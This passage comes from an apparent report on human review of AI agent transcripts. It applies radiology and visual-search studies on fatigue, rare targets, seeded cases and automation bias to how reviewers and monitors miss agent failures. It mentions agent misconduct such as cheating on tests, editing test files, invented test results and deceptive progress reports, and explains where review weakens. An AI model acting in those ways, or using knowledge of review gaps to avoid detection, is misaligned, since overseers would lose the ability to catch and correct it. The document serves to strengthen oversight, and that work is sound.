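Fatigue can also build up over a whole day, and the results for that are different. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) reports an American study of about 97,000 screening examinations, in which less experienced radiologists recalled more women as the day went on. The effect appeared with tomosynthesis, which produces hundreds of thin images per examination instead of four. For radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of a recall rose by 11.5% an hour, which would nearly double them over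 six hours. More experienced radiologists showed no increase with either type of image.

One of the researchers attributes the pattern to fatigue, and suggests that experienced radiologists do more of the work automatically. However, the study measured recalls by the hour, not tiredness. We also can't tell from a rise in recalls whether these radiologists missed more cancers.

English readers showed a smaller effect of the same kind. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, describe an analysis of the reading-order trial's data in which women were 7% more likely to be recalled if a reader judged their mammograms in the evening. Cancer detection did not clearly vary with the time of day. Readers therefore seem to flag less as a session goes on but may flag more late in the day, so a single concept of "fatigue" is a poor predictor of how much they will flag.

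Laboratory experiments have compared radiologists before and after a day's work, with mixed results. Many of them score accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two kinds of case. In the experiments that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review:

- 40 radiologists and trainees scored 0.885 on bone fractures before work and 0.852 after it.
- 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours found major fractures as well as a rested group did.
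- 12 radiologists and trainees fell from 0.926 to 0.806 after an overnight shift.

In another experiment, trainees' accuracy at detecting lung nodules in chest CT scans fell from 79% to 75% after a day's work, while qualified radiologists showed no such difference. Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell suggest in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* that actively controlling the display may offset some of the fatigue.

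Hospital work provides some evidence that fatigue harms reading. When trainees worked for more than ten hours, 2% of their reports from the last two hours had a major discrepancy with the final report, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. The evidence for harm is therefore stronger for very long shifts and inexperienced readers than for an expert's ordinary working day.

### Cases with many images

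Reading a mammogram takes about a minute, so these studies provide little evidence about cases that demand sustained attention. Scans with many images are more like transcripts. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six laboratory studies, one of which used 100 chest CT scans with 20 images each. Sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points over that session. It fell by 8 points over 100 chest X-rays and did not fall significantly in two shorter mammogram sessions.

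The CT result is striking, but it is not a reliable forecast for transcripts. Half the scans contained a nodule, and the readers knew it was a test. The software scrolled through the images at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down when they felt their attention slipping. The study also used only a few case orders, so some of the later scans may have been harder.

In a more recent study, *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI* (2024), Jones, Marshall and colleagues had 43 mammogram readers each judge 125 breast MRI scans at their own pace. Accuracy tended to worsen once readers had read more than 50 scans in one batch, about an hour's work at their median speeds. The researchers suggest that more images per case may tire readers sooner. This is plausible but unproven, because readers chose their own batch sizes and were reading a test set.

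### What carries over to transcript review

Transcript reviewers, like mammogram readers, work at their own pace and can look at the evidence again, whereas a radar operator who looks away for a second may miss the signal. These two conditions should protect reviewers from the classic vigilance decrement.

Transcript review makes very different demands on memory, because a reviewer has to connect events many pages apart. Laboratory studies found that performance declined more steeply in tasks that load working memory. Each case also takes much longer. At the median English speed, a reader gets through 200 mammograms in two hours, but a reviewer who needs an hour per transcript would finish only two. The screening studies measured how verdicts change from one case to the next, and none of them measured how attention changes within a single hour-long case.

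None of the claims people might make about reviewer fatigue has been measured on transcripts in these studies, but some have better support than others:

| Claim about transcript reviewers | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| They flag less as a session goes on | Large studies of mammogram readers in England and Norway |
| They miss more failures as a session goes on | A small fall in Norway, an uncertain one in England and a large one in the CT experiment |
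| They do worse after a long day | Mixed experiments, with more consistent effects after overnight shifts |
| They miss more in the later parts of a long transcript | No direct evidence |
| They need a compulsory break every 20 to 30 minutes | Rules from other fields, with little support from real work |

The most relevant evidence for the last claim is a field study of airport baggage screeners, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise. One group worked for 20 minutes at a time, and the other could work for up to an hour and choose when to rest. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats, though detection declined over time when bags came quickly. A review team could reasonably let reviewers choose their own breaks, as long as it doesn't press them to finish a fixed number of transcripts.

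Two reviewers would gain more from reading a long transcript in different orders the more steeply their attention declines. As an invented example, suppose each reviewer catches 90% of failures in the half they read first and 30% in the half they read second, with failures spread evenly and independent errors. If both read in the same order, they would both miss 25% of the failures. If one started with the second half, they would both miss 7%. However, reading out of order could make events harder to follow.

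A team can check whether its reviewers' verdicts drift during a session by shuffling the transcripts separately for each reviewer and recording the time of every verdict. With flags alone, the team would need about 3,000 transcripts read early in a session and 3,000 read late to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one in the English trial, from 4.66% to 3.24%. A suspicion score for every transcript carries more information than a yes or no, and could reveal a change in threshold with far fewer readings. To learn whether reviewers are also missing more failures, the team would need to place transcripts with known failures at random points in the session.

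## Why readers miss what they rarely see

Placing known failures among a reviewer's transcripts would measure how many the reviewer misses. It would also make failures less rare, which may help the reviewer find them. People miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an early demonstration from 2005, in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

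Volunteers with little at stake may stop trying when they find nothing, so evidence from trained readers at work is more useful.

### The Boston experiment

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists at a Boston hospital read the same 100 mammograms at two prevalences of cancer. Fifty of the mammograms contained a cancer. Screening had caught some of these cancers, and the others were visible in hindsight on mammograms that a reader had passed one or two years before the diagnosis. The other 50 mammograms came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years.

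Over nine months, the researchers added these cases to the hospital's screening work under invented names. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and each case went to one of them, who did not know it belonged to the study. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a study case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a test session of about three hours.

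| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Test session, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms, share of normal cases | 20% | 27% |
| d′ (calculated from the rates above) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion *c* (calculated the same way) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses is too large to put down to chance, but the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the test session, and the other eight were each found by at least one, so the evidence was on the images. This alone doesn't show that rarity caused the misses, because colleagues often catch a cancer that one reader misses. The evidence for rarity is the difference in miss rates, which were 30% in the clinic and 12% in the test session.

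Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the test session differed in more than prevalence, which they saw no way to avoid. Radiologists would have noticed if half the women in the clinic had cancer, and a test session with 1% prevalence would have required thousands of normal cases. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder for real patients. But flags in the test session had no consequences, and a radiologist who knows that no healthy woman will be called back may flag more readily at any prevalence.

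It is also unclear how much of the increase in misses came from a stricter threshold. If the radiologists had kept the d′ of the test session and only raised their threshold until false alarms fell to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers. The rest of the increase would reflect poorer discrimination in the clinic. However, the 20% is based on 10 false alarms in 50 normal cases. If the true rate was 10%, which is barely consistent with that count, a stricter threshold could explain the whole increase.

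Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that rarity might cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening. That estimate is probably too high for screening as a whole, because all 50 of the Boston cancers were visible, whereas about 80% of English interval cancers did not show on the earlier mammogram. Readers would have missed those however common cancer was.

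Even if rarity was only part of the cause, the Boston result suggests that teams may overestimate how well their reviewers will do in ordinary work. Validation sets usually contain many failures, because a team needs enough of them to measure sensitivity. A reviewer who catches 88% of failures in such a set may catch far fewer when failures are rare.

### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

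Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a leading explanation of the effect, which Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010. A searcher examines one item after another and makes two kinds of decision:

- **Whether an item is a target.** When targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence before they say yes.
- **Whether to stop searching.** When targets are rare, searchers give up sooner, and may never look at the target.

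Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggested the same two changes to explain why readers flag less as a session goes on.

A stricter threshold can be a sensible response to rarity. To minimise the total harm from errors, a reader should flag a case only if

likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here *p* is the prevalence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the target is present than if it is absent. If both errors are equally bad, the ratio must exceed 1 at a prevalence of 50%, 99 at 1%, and 999 at one in 1,000. Evans and colleagues similarly say that it is usually wise to be conservative about reporting very rare events.

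In screening, though, a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. If missing a failure does 1,000 times as much harm as investigating a false alarm, and one transcript in 1,000 contains a failure, the two factors in the formula almost cancel. The reviewer should then flag any transcript whose evidence points even slightly towards a failure. A reviewer who adjusts for the rarity of failures but not for the harm of missing them will require far too much evidence before flagging a transcript.

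People may be less inclined to stop searching early when they have to work through material by hand. In *No stone unturned*, Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) asked 103 people to look for a T among Ls on the faces of virtual cubes, which they had to rotate to see every side. The T was present in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. The 10% group missed a larger share of the Ts but searched just as thoroughly. When there was no T, both groups uncovered about 95% of the faces and turned the cubes equally fast. When Ts were rare, the T had been in view in 92% of the misses.

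This task resembles transcript review more than a single image does, because transcript reviewers also have to scroll and open items to see everything. It suggests that a record of which pages a reviewer opened is weak evidence of what they noticed. The comparison is limited, because an exhaustive search of eight cubes took only about 40 seconds. Dewis and colleagues expect people to be less thorough in messier searches, and reviewers cannot thoroughly review a run of 13 million tokens.

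### Mind wandering

Some of the same researchers have proposed mind wandering as another cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 trials. After a quarter of the trials, people reported whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, prevalence added little once the model included mind wandering. The researchers conclude that mind wandering explains much but not all of the low-prevalence effect.

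The study's results give reasons to doubt that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. Mind wandering increased false alarms and slowed searches with no target, whereas rarity usually reduces false alarms and speeds up those searches. The low-prevalence group clearly reported more mind wandering only on trials that contained a target, and people could not have known in advance which trials those were. Finding a target may pull a person's attention back to the task, in which case some of the reported mind wandering would result from missing the target.

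Boredom could still be a bigger problem in transcript review, where a reviewer may spend an hour on one normal case.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each contrasted performance when 1% to 30% of cases contained a target with performance when 40% to 60% did. They expressed changes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

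| | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Ability to discriminate (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The negative sign means that people were stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare. A shift of almost two standard deviations is very large. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. On average, d′ did not change reliably, although the wide range for new studies means it could change in some tasks, possibly including the Boston one.

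The threshold figure may be too high. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when small studies that find little go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation, and that unpublished results would not overturn the finding. They are probably right about the direction of the shift, since even the range predicted for a new study is entirely negative. Its size is less certain, partly because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to be included.

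Most of the comparisons also used prevalences of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. The shift was larger when the two prevalences were further apart, so reviewers would probably apply a stricter threshold at one failure per 1,000 transcripts, but how much stricter is mostly guesswork.

When people learned after every case whether they had been right, their threshold shifted about one standard deviation more than it did without feedback, which is a large difference. If targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that people were right to pass a case, which strengthens their expectation that the next case will be normal. Summaries at the end of a block of cases had no such effect, but all six of those results came from one publication.

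### When rare categories widen

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes experiments that Levari and colleagues published in 2018. When people judged whether dots were blue or purple, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rarer. People also judged more neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more ambiguous research proposals to be unethical when unethical ones became rare.

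A person who keeps answering "no" and gets no feedback cannot tell whether targets are rare or their standard is too strict. If they suspect it is too strict, they may start to accept weaker examples.

Lyu and colleagues looked for both effects with images of white blood cells. Twenty-five novices and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists, had to identify blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. Partway through each block, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback after every cell, both groups became stricter, but the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. Lyu and colleagues consider the widening effect weaker and less consistent than the low-prevalence effect. It appears most reliably when a category has no clear boundary and people have neither feedback nor prior knowledge of how common the targets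 are.

A reviewer can usually establish whether an agent edited a test file, but whether a progress report is deceptive may be a matter of degree. A reviewer who sees no clear deception for weeks might start flagging mild exaggeration, and the team could mistake the extra flags for a change in the agents. None of these studies tested this on transcripts. A team could check for this shift in reviewers' standards by having them judge the same borderline examples every few months, mixed in with new ones.

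In the blood-cell experiment, some novices first did a block with feedback that ended with 240 cells at 20% prevalence. They stayed strict about calling cells blasts in the next block, even though half the cells were blasts again and feedback had stopped. Their criterion averaged 0.89, compared with 0.04 for novices who began without feedback. Reviewers whose training ends with a long run of confirmed normal transcripts might likewise start work with too strict a threshold for flagging problems.

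### Remedies without seeded cases

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed to remove the effect in laboratory experiments:

- making people wait before they could answer
- showing half of the items at a time
- using an eye tracker to point out the areas a person had not looked at
- filming people as they searched, which improved detection overall but left the effect of rarity unchanged.

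Transcript teams might consider similar measures, such as a minimum reading time or a display of unread pages. These could have other benefits, but the laboratory results give little reason to expect them to eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

Double reading has had mixed results. Both readers see equally few targets, so both may become stricter about what they flag, which would be one more reason they miss the same cases.

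In another experiment, people picked the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. This task is no use on its own, because it produces a suspect in every case. The effect returned when researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target.

The first step might still be useful in transcript review. Reviewers could mark the most suspicious passage in every transcript, including those they pass, and a colleague could then judge a sample of these passages. These experiments didn't test that arrangement, and it would work only for failures that are visible in a short passage.

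Kunar and colleagues tried to change how people felt about their errors. Students with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a pasted-in cancer, with 20 students in each group. One group received false reports that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. They missed fewer cancers than students who received no reports, but raised more false alarms, and their d′ was no better. Students who received false reports of poor performance on both misses and false alarms raised more false alarms, without any clear reduction in misses.

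Honest encouragement worked better. Students who read a passage about the dangers of misdiagnosis missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral one, with no clear increase in false alarms. The gain may be smaller for professionals, who already know why the work matters. False reports would be a poor choice for a review team in any case, because reviewers who discovered the deception would have little reason to trust later feedback.

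### Seeded cases in the laboratory

Adding known targets to the workload has been more successful. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a weapon. The researchers interspersed ten bursts of 40 bags, half of them containing a weapon, and told people whether they were right during the bursts. People then missed no larger a share of the rare weapons than of the weapons in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without them (d′) stayed about the same. Later studies of airport screeners and of specialists who read cervical samples found that bursts also improved d′.

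The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases, according to Chen and Howe. A team could avoid this by spreading the known targets throughout the workload. Becker and colleagues tested both methods on 102 students, who searched for a T among Ls. Each student judged 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had a target, and 50 extra displays with feedback. Some students saw the extra displays in one block in the middle, and half of those displays had targets. Other students saw them at random points, and all 50 had targets. Both methods improved detection of targets in the ordinary displays by a similar amount, with almost no false alarms.

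The next experiment tested whether the benefit extends to other targets. Students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the seeded displays contained each letter. Detection improved most for a letter that appeared in all of them, less for one that appeared in only some, and not at all for one that appeared in none.

In a further experiment with eye tracking, 32 students found 75.6% of targets with seeding and 68.0% without it. With seeding, they looked first at items that resembled the more common seed and were less likely to pass over a target without looking at it, but they did not look at more items before giving up. Seeding therefore seems to have helped by directing their attention to particular features, not by making the search more thorough.

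Seeds can differ from the real targets and still help. In the 2007 experiment, the guns and knives in the bursts were different from those in the rest of the task. People also found a rare tool more often when another tool was common. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Seeds seem to help only if the searcher treats them and the real targets as one category.

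Chen and Howe's own experiments had less encouraging results. They tested whether a programme could replace its second reader with seeded cases without adding reading time. In the double-reading arrangement, two people judged every image and a third settled disagreements. In the seeded arrangement, one person judged each image, and the time saved was used to read extra images, all containing a target, which raised target prevalence from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked the flagged images.

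When the target was a faint T, seeding increased hits, and there was weak evidence that it improved discrimination. In the second experiment, the targets were blurred discs that imitated tumours and were easy to confuse with the background. Hits increased again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and discrimination (d′) did not improve. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

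The result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of seeding because the two arrangements also differed in the number of first readers and in how reviewers checked the flags. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, mostly students.

Becker and colleagues may have seen no such increase in false alarms because their target, a T, is easy to recognise once a person looks at it. A laxer threshold produces few false alarms with such targets, but many when normal cases look much like targets.

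Suppose that seeding made the reviewer in the earlier example, with 70% sensitivity and a 3% false-alarm rate, flag transcripts more readily without improving d′. If the false-alarm rate tripled to 9%, sensitivity would rise to about 86%. In 10,000 transcripts with 10 failures, the reviewer would find between one and two more failures and raise 600 more false alarms, or nearly 400 for each extra failure. If seeding instead raised sensitivity by 8 percentage points with no extra false alarms, as it roughly did in the letter searches, the reviewer would find about one more failure. A team can tell which is happening only if it counts false alarms as well as detected seeds.

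### Threat images at airports

Airports already use seeded cases routinely. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to images of passengers' bags. Regulators in many countries require it. Airports use it to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much.

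A screener who spots one of these threats learns at once that it was a projection. Becker and colleagues add that screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take further training. They also cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not, and screeners said the system made their work more engaging. But airports that adopt the system may differ from the rest in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the improvement comes from seeding.

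Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Transcript teams would face the same problem if they seeded transcripts with invented failures or failures from an old model. Reviewers might learn to recognise the seeds by an outdated tool name or an unusual prompt, and their scores on seeds would then overstate how many real failures they find. Real failures from recent runs would make better seeds, if the team has enough of them.

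### What seeding might do for transcript reviewers

Any prediction about transcripts is an inference from these visual search experiments, none of which involved reading. Working out what an agent intended is quite different from looking for a letter T. The most likely benefit is that reviewers get better at finding the kinds of failure they have recently seen. If most of the seeded examples show agents cheating on tests, reviewers may pay closer attention to test files and scoring code, but they may get little or no better at detecting an agent that hides information from its user.

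Even experts can miss things when their focus is narrow. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The researchers had added a black gorilla to five slices of one scan, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. Seeds that all show one kind of failure might similarly draw attention away from unexpected failures. Becker and colleagues found no clear loss in detection of targets absent from the seeds, so this remains a possibility to watch for.

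Several choices could reduce the risk. Seeds should cover the main kinds of failure and vary within each kind. Reviewers should learn promptly about any seed they missed, because feedback seemed to help with the less common seeds in the letter searches. It is best not to routinely confirm that normal transcripts were normal, since this probably makes reviewers stricter. Some reviewers could work without a list of known failures and report anything that seems odd.

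The proportion of seeded cases also matters. Seeds made up between a sixth and a quarter of the workload in Becker and colleagues' experiments. The 100 cases in Boston were so thinly spread that Evans and colleagues did not expect them to change how radiologists read. A team can therefore measure a reviewer's misses with a few seeds but may need many more to reduce them, which adds many hours of reviewing if each transcript takes an hour ("A review plan for ten thousand transcripts" covers how many to use).

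Reviewers who read only transcripts that a monitor has flagged already see failures more often, so they may need less seeding. If one in five of their transcripts contains a failure, they should have a less strict threshold than reviewers who read unfiltered transcripts.

A team could test whether seeds narrow reviewers' attention by copying the T and O experiment. Half the reviewers would receive mostly seeds that show cheating, and the other half mostly seeds that show unauthorised actions. After a few weeks, both groups would receive the same mixture of new seeds. If each group found more of the kind it had practised on, the team would know that its seeds were training reviewers to find particular failures, and that scores on familiar kinds of seed would poorly predict scores on new kinds.

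## Readers who are shown the machine's verdict

A team can also draw a reviewer's attention to possible failures by showing a monitor's verdict. The reviewer may then accept a wrong verdict, which psychologists call automation bias, or dismiss a correct one. Breast screening provides evidence on both errors, because radiologists have spent more than two decades working with software that marks suspicious areas.

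### Computer-aided detection

The older programs, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marked places on a mammogram that might show cancer. A radiologist then decided whether to act on each mark. Screening programmes hoped that one reader using CAD could replace two readers.

The best test was a British trial that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2008. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) describes it in a review of the evidence. The mammograms of 28,204 women were judged both by one reader with software and by two readers. One reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. However, one reader with software recalled 3.9% of the women, while two readers recalled 3.4%, a difference of about 140 women.

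One reader with software and two readers found nearly the same number of cancers, but some of the cancers they found were different. Both methods found 170 of the 227 cancers. The detection rates imply that one reader with software found about 28 of the others, and two readers found about 29. Some of this difference would arise between any two readings of the same images, because readers are inconsistent.

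Azavedo and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to show whether the two methods were equally accurate. They started with 1,049 abstracts, and only this trial was good enough for their final assessment. Its follow-up was incomplete, which probably made both methods look more sensitive than they were.

In the United States, where one reader per mammogram is more common, clinics mostly used the software with a single reader. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites large American studies by Fenton (2007) and Lehman (2015) as evidence that the software did little to improve cancer detection, at an estimated cost of more than $400 million a year. Lehman's study compared mammograms read with and without the software at many centres and found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or cancer detection.

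False marks may be part of the reason. Azavedo and colleagues cite an estimate of two false marks per examination, or 400 for every mark on a cancer. A radiologist who ignored every mark would have been right in roughly 99.7% of cases. Current systems are far more selective. In the Stockholm trial described below, the AI flagged about 12 women without a detected cancer for each woman with one.

The old results are therefore a poor guide to how accurate AI is now, but there is also little evidence on showing a single reader marks from newer AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, estimated that single readers detected 31% more cancers with these marks. That estimate came from only two American studies and was compatible with anything from a 10% fall to a 91% rise.

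### Accepting a wrong verdict

In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

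Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the experts gave the wrong grade more than half the time. The figures don't show how they would have done unaided. A wrong grade doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since two neighbouring grades can lead to the same decision.

Another experiment did include unaided reading. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists judged 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer.

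| | Readers alone | Readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, of 379 | 318 (84%) | 295 (78%) | 261 (69%) |
| False alarms, of 379 normal cases | 126 (33%) | 57 (15%) | 15 (4%) |

The AI caught fewer cancers than the readers did and raised far fewer false alarms. When readers saw its output, their results moved towards the AI's on both measures, with 23 more missed cancers and 69 fewer false alarms. By the formulas in the first section, d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, so the readers became better at separating cancers from normal cases. They missed more cancers because they also adopted a stricter threshold.

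This may have been a correction as much as a bias. Radiologists flagged 34% of the same examinations when they first read them in ordinary screening, while unaided readers in the experiment flagged 59%. The high prevalence of cancer in the test set probably made readers flag more, and an AI calibrated for ordinary screening may have brought them back towards their usual threshold. A team that tests reviewers and a monitor together on transcripts with an unusually high failure rate could therefore misjudge the monitor's effect in daily use.

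The most dangerous wrong verdict is an all-clear. In earlier laboratory experiments by Kunar and others, people missed more cancers when the software had failed to mark them than when they had no software at all. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether this still happens when the software shows a message beside the image and draws nothing on it. They recruited 152 people without medical training. Each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a pasted-in cancer. The software was right about two thirds of the images with cancer and two thirds of those without. Each of four groups saw a different set of messages:

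| Group | Message when the software suspected cancer | Message when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Across the groups, people missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them. This difference was larger in the groups that saw a message on every image, and those groups also missed more cancers overall. The first group missed the fewest. False alarms did not differ significantly between the groups.

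Contrary to the other results, people in the second group missed more cancers when the message correctly warned of one than when there was no message, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. No group worked without software, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these messages was better than none. The results do suggest that a monitor's display should leave out statements such as "no failure found", which may encourage a reviewer to stop looking.

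### Dismissing a correct flag

The opposite error is easiest to see when software acts as an extra reader and people decide whether to act on its flags. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of them flagged a woman, two radiologists, who could now see the AI's score and marks, discussed the case and decided whether to recall her.

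In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report that the AI and one radiologist found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The AI and one radiologist flagged 21% more women, but discussion of the flagged cases removed so many false alarms that 4% fewer women were recalled. The AI and both radiologists together found 269 cancers.

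How the panel treated a flag depended on who had raised it, as a table in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* shows:

| Flagged by | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

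When only the AI had flagged a woman, the panel recalled her about a third as often as when only one radiologist had. Among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged by only one radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues think the panel tended to dismiss AI-only flags because its members knew that two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious.

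The difference in recall rates alone would not establish this, because a panel could dismiss most AI flags and still keep nearly all the cancers if the AI's false alarms were easy to recognise. But about one in 100 AI-only flags turned out to be cancer, compared with one in 200 flags from a single radiologist, so an AI flag deserved at least as much attention as a colleague's.

The panel dismissed about 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged, and the decisive figure is how many of them had cancer. If one in 100 had a detectable cancer, the panel missed about 18 cancers, almost as many as the 19 it found among women flagged only by the AI. The 2023 results came too early to show the actual number, but Dembrower and colleagues planned to look for later cancers after 23 months.

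Two other studies used AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women in Germany, and a panel of two readers and a programme director judged the AI's flags. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), a single radiologist reviewed the AI's flags on cases that both readers had passed. The Swedish and German figures below are the results of all three readers minus those of double reading.

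| | Sweden | Germany | Ng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags needing an extra decision | 1,898 | 861 | 2,606 |
| Women recalled because of them | 87 (4.6%) | 149 (17%) | 70 (2.7%) |
| Cancers found | 19 | 10 | 24 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 22 | 7 | 34 |
| Cancers per 100 flags | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The German panel recalled nearly four times as large a share of these women as the Swedish panel did, but found about the same number of cancers per flag. This hints that most of the flags the Swedish panel dismissed were false alarms, but the studies used different software and thresholds, and cancer was more common among the German women. Lehnen and colleagues also did not follow the women long enough to find cancers among those the panel dismissed.

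In Germany, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a slower-growing type, while the 13 cancers that a radiologist found and the AI missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Letting the AI replace a reader would have meant missing four or five cancers in exchange for the ten extra it found.

A 2026 study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, does report what happened to dismissed flags. Its AI took the place of the second reader, and pairs of human readers arbitrated. They overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer:

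- Screening had found 13 of these cancers.
- Another 28 were interval cancers.
- The other 52 came to light at the next screening round.

Not all of these were mistakes by the arbiters. Independent experts had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. These women did have cancer, but the AI's marks gave the arbiters no valid reason to recall them. The clearest cases of a wrongly dismissed flag are the 24 women in whom the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other places, and in the last four, only one of several cancers.

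Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all cases that went to arbitration with AI. The arbiters may have dismissed some flags because the marked area had looked much the same years before.

A monitor might likewise flag the right transcript but cite the wrong passage, such as a harmless file deletion in a run where the agent also invented test results. A reviewer who checks only the cited passage will conclude that the flag was false. Dismissing a passage and dismissing a transcript should therefore be separate decisions.

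*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) provides a small test of whether readers dismiss an AI's findings because they distrust machines. An AI read first and a person second. In 1,760 readings, the second reader missed 45 cancers, of which the AI had flagged 13 and missed 32. Readers dismissed seven of the 13 flagged cancers when they knew that the first reader was an AI, and six when the study concealed it. The numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that concealment solves the problem.

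### A reviewer who confirmed 67 transcripts in one step

Both errors matter when people check a monitor, because teams often treat agreement between the person and the monitor as evidence that the monitor works. An October 2026 audit shows that such agreement can be weak evidence.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Simple programs then labelled each transcript to record whether the final answer was correct, whether the agent had recovered from a wrong result, whether that result mattered to the answer and whether the agent had checked the calculation.

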